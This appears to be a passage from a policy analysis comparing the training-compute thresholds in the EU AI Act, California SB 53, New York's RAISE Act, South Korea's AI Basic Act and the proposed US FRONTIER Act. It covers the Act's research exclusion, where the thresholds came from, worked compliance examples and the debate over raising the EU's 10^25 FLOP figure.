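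The Act also has an exclusion for research, which explicitly mentions models. Under Article 2(6), in the copy published by activeMind.legal, the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Because of the word "sole", a company cannot rely on this exclusion if it trains a model as research and then sells it.

Even academics may lose the exclusion when they share their work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who post models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside a conference paper could be liable, because the Act's drafters did not allow for this practice. The risk seems small for a university that gives a model away outside any commercial activity. The Commission also raised its indicative threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP after deciding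 that the smaller models in its draft, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, were not representative of the models the Act should cover.

At 10^25 FLOP the research exclusion hardly matters, because few research groups can afford a training run of that size. Such a run takes 10,000 chips 29 days, or about seven million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, that is about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. An organisation that spends that much on a model usually wants to sell it, and then it can no longer claim that research was the sole purpose.

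## Have other governments adopted 10^25, and would they follow a change?

No major jurisdiction outside the EU is known to have adopted the 10^25 FLOP threshold. California, New York and South Korea have each written a compute threshold into law, but all three chose 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. A model kept off the EU market can still fall under these laws if it meets the higher threshold. The EU's figure may also change, because France, Germany and a number of experts want the Commission to revise it.

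### The thresholds side by side

| Law | Threshold | Compute counted | Other tests | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Training and fine-tuning before release, and the generation of private synthetic data | None, but the provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models | August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training compute, with no further detail | None | October 2023 to January 2025 |
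| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Full duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | The system must also be state of the art and able to cause widespread, significant harm | 22 January 2026 |

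President Biden's executive order required companies to tell the federal government about their largest training runs, how they protected the resulting parameters, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

California's law has two tiers, according to the statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. This last duty applies even to models that the developer never releases, which the EU Act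 mostly does not cover.

California's law is narrower in another respect. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, some kinds of incident are reportable only if they actually cause harm. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified on that ground.

New York uses the same threshold and revenue test but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires large developers to register with a state office and help pay its costs. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

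South Korea's safety duties apply only to models that meet its compute threshold and two other conditions, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The developer of such a model must run a risk-management programme, update its risk assessments every quarter, and report safety incidents to the science ministry within 24 hours. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the safety duties a world first, although the EU's had applied since the previous August.

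The Korean threshold, like the others, is a total number of operations, as is clear from the wording of the draft decree in Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. Some English accounts mistakenly give it in operations per second, a measure of speed.

Other governments have no compute threshold. Japan's 2025 law on AI promotes research and use, and imposes no special duties on large models. Britain has repeatedly delayed its planned bill on frontier AI, and China regulates generative AI by what a service does and who can use it. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are the most likely to adopt 10^25, because they adopt most EU single-market law through the European Economic Area Agreement. But that agreement is a treaty, so if they adopted the threshold, that would not show it can spread without one.

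### Where 10^26 came from

The American figure, 10^26, is slightly older than the European one. Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023, about six weeks before EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act, so the order cannot have been a response to a threshold already in EU law. The Commerce Department used 10^26 again in a January 2025 export-control rule, which the Trump administration dropped that May.

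The wording of California's law also suggests a US federal source. SB 53 counts training compute in "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase that appears in Biden's order. The EU Act refers to a "cumulative amount of computation" and does not mention integer operations. The phrase was already in SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill by the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that a report Newsom had commissioned on frontier AI encouraged Wiener to try again with a bill about transparency.

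SB 53's findings credit that report's authors and describe safety frameworks as a practice that major developers had already adopted, but they do not mention the EU. Together with the number and the borrowed phrase, this omission makes a European origin for the threshold very unlikely, though it would be weak evidence on its own because American politicians gain nothing by crediting Brussels.

New York took the final text of its AI safety law from California. The legislature had first passed a version that combined 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), and then replaced much of it with California's wording. Both states' findings even list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*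 (2026) likewise traces the definitions of covered developers to California. The law thus did spread almost word for word, but from California rather than the EU.

South Korea is the most informative case because its government recorded which foreign thresholds it considered. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release in unofficial translation, attributes the threshold to advances in technology and to foreign trends "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". A footnote lists the EU's 10^25 beside California's 10^26, so the ministry knew the European figure when it chose the American one. The ministry also said that it wanted to promote the industry more than regulate it, and the higher threshold covers fewer developers. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible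 management* that the government then finalised the decree largely as drafted.

Europe may still have influenced other parts of the Korean law. The ministry cites the EU Act as a precedent for excluding military and national-security uses. Korea's parliament also passed its law six months after the EU adopted the AI Act, so it could have taken the idea of a statutory compute threshold from either the EU or the United States. Korea might therefore be an example of the EU's method spreading, but it is clear evidence against the spread of the 10^25 figure.

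### Federal law in the United States

Congress could replace the state thresholds, and the White House has pressed for this. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted on Mondaq). In a later framework, the White House called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. The law firm DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets for a legal challenge.

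In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they turned part of the wider proposal into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By early December Congress had apparently not passed it.

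The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, also starts at 10^26 FLOP and repeats the phrase from Biden's order. Unlike the state laws, it combines a revenue test with a spending test. A developer is "large" if over three years it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million and a research budget of $2 billion would owe only the lighter duties in California, but under the bill it would have to publish a framework and pay for an independent audit every year. The bill would also make any loss of control over a frontier model a reportable incident, even if it hurt no one.

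If Congress passed the bill and overrode the state laws, the American threshold would stay at 10^26. If it overrode them without setting its own standard, the United States would have no compute threshold.

### Three models in three jurisdictions

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion releases three closed models in the EU, California and South Korea in late 2026. The table shows the duties each model would trigger under the general-purpose and frontier rules.

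| Training compute | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary (Article 53) | None | None |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The same, plus notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security (Articles 52 and 55) | None | None |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | As for the model above | Published framework, transparency report, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Risk management, incident response and documentation for the ministry, if the model meets the two other tests |

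The laws differ most on the middle model. EU law requires the company to treat it as one of the most powerful models in the world, while the Californian and Korean frontier rules give it the same status as a model a sixth of its size. Kimi K3 probably falls in this middle range, since a plausible estimate puts its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the company's revenue were only $100 million, its EU duties would not change. In California it would no longer need a framework for the largest model, though it would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents. South Korea's rules on labelling AI-generated content do not depend on compute, so they apply to services built on all three models.

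### Why one market can set the scope for all

Any model above 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold in California and South Korea, is also above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the company wants one worldwide rule for deciding which models go through its heavier safety process, a rule that starts at 10^25 will satisfy the EU and cover every model that meets the compute test in the other two jurisdictions. The EU would then in effect set the scope of the company's policy everywhere, even if no other legislature changed its law.

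The duties do not nest in the same way, because no government has the strictest rule on every point. South Korea has the shortest deadline for reporting incidents, at 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours, and the EU Code allows two to fifteen days, depending on severity. California requires large developers to publish their full frameworks, apart from justified redactions, whereas signatories of the EU Code send the full framework to the AI Office and need only publish a summary. A company that met the strictest rule on each point would combine the EU's threshold with South Korea's deadline and California's publication rule.

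A company may also apply each law's definition separately instead of adopting a single rule, as OpenAI did in its governance framework. A model that a company keeps in-house may fall under California's law but not the EU's. If a large developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in San Francisco and used it only for its own research, California's duties on internal use would apply, but the EU's probably would not.

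### How many models are above the line?

When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, outside estimates put GPT-4 and at most a few other models above it. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33, partly inferred from benchmark scores, or up to 55 including models it could not rule out. Prović and Soder also gave a figure of about 33 in July 2025, but this is probably Epoch AI's count rather than independent confirmation. By April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

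Prović and Soder see a discrepancy between the 33 models and the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters had in mind. But one company can have several models, and 15 providers with a little over two each would account for all 33. Seven of the Code's signatories probably have a model above the threshold, as do Meta and at least four Chinese developers (ByteDance, Huawei, Moonshot and Zhipu). That makes 12, though some of the Chinese models may never have reached the EU market. The list is surely incomplete, but the number of providers in the EU does not yet seem to be far outside the drafters' range.

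The trend is a better argument for revising the threshold than the current count. Many companies can now afford the roughly $14 million that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs. They would have to submit the same kind of safety reports as OpenAI even if their models were well behind the frontier.

### The push to raise it

In July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France has an obvious interest, since Mistral AI is the only European signatory that probably has a model above 10^25 FLOP. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, also supported a revision and wanted a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. Article 52 already allows rebuttal in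 exceptional cases, so they presumably wanted an easier or clearer procedure.

Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. The two reasons for change listed in Article 51, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, can support opposite changes. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP affordable for companies well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise the number. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. If the threshold is meant to find the most advanced models, it should still rise, because those models are improving too. If it is meant to catch any model that could help someone build a weapon, it should stay where it is or fall.

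The Act mostly supports the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But its definition of systemic risk also refers to harm to public health and safety, and a model does not become less dangerous because a competitor has trained a larger one. A higher threshold would be easier to defend if the Commission were ready to designate dangerous models below it, but the AI Office is short of the staff this would require.

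The effect of a single increase would not last long. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, roughly its recent pace, it will grow tenfold in about 20 months. As many models would then exceed 10^26 FLOP in 2028 as exceed 10^25 now. The Commission could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the number of covered models steadier, but a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on training runs its competitors had not yet disclosed.

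The Commission has moved slowly on the threshold. It planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. In April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The threshold was unchanged in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July, and there was no public sign of a delegated act by early December. If the Commission adopted one that month, the new threshold would normally not apply before March 2027 because of the three-month objection period.

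### What a change would do abroad

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, only the largest of the company's three models would still be presumed to pose systemic risk. The company would no longer owe the Article 55 duties for the middle model, unless the Commission found on other grounds that it posed systemic risk. This would be true wherever the company was based, and no foreign government would have to act. If the company had been testing the middle model worldwide only because of EU law, it could stop.

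Some company policies would also adjust automatically. OpenAI's governance framework and Microsoft's initial tests cover the models that EU law classifies as posing systemic risk, so their scope would shrink if the legal category did. Microsoft would still have to edit the footnote that uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as a fallback. Google and Anthropic rely on capability tests, so they would not need to change their policies.

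Foreign statutes would not change automatically if the EU changed its threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. It must take international standards into account, which might give a new EU figure some weight, but it must align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. South Korea's government could change its number by amending the decree. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the American threshold but not lower it. A country that had adopted 10^25 would keep the old figure unless its law referred to the EU's threshold instead of stating a number.

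An EU threshold of 10^26 FLOP would match those in California, New York and South Korea, but the EU would be adopting the American figure. A smaller increase, say to 5 × 10^25, would still leave the EU with a threshold of its own.

Even with the same number, the laws would not cover exactly the same models. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data for it. The Commission's method counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the new threshold. California's statute does not list data generation among the compute that counts, so the developer could argue that its model was still below California's threshold.

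The laws also treat modified models differently. If one company releases an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and another trains it further with 7 × 10^25, the second company becomes a provider under the EU guidelines because it used more than a third of the original compute. On a plain reading of California's law, it is not a frontier developer because it has not itself used 10^26 FLOP.
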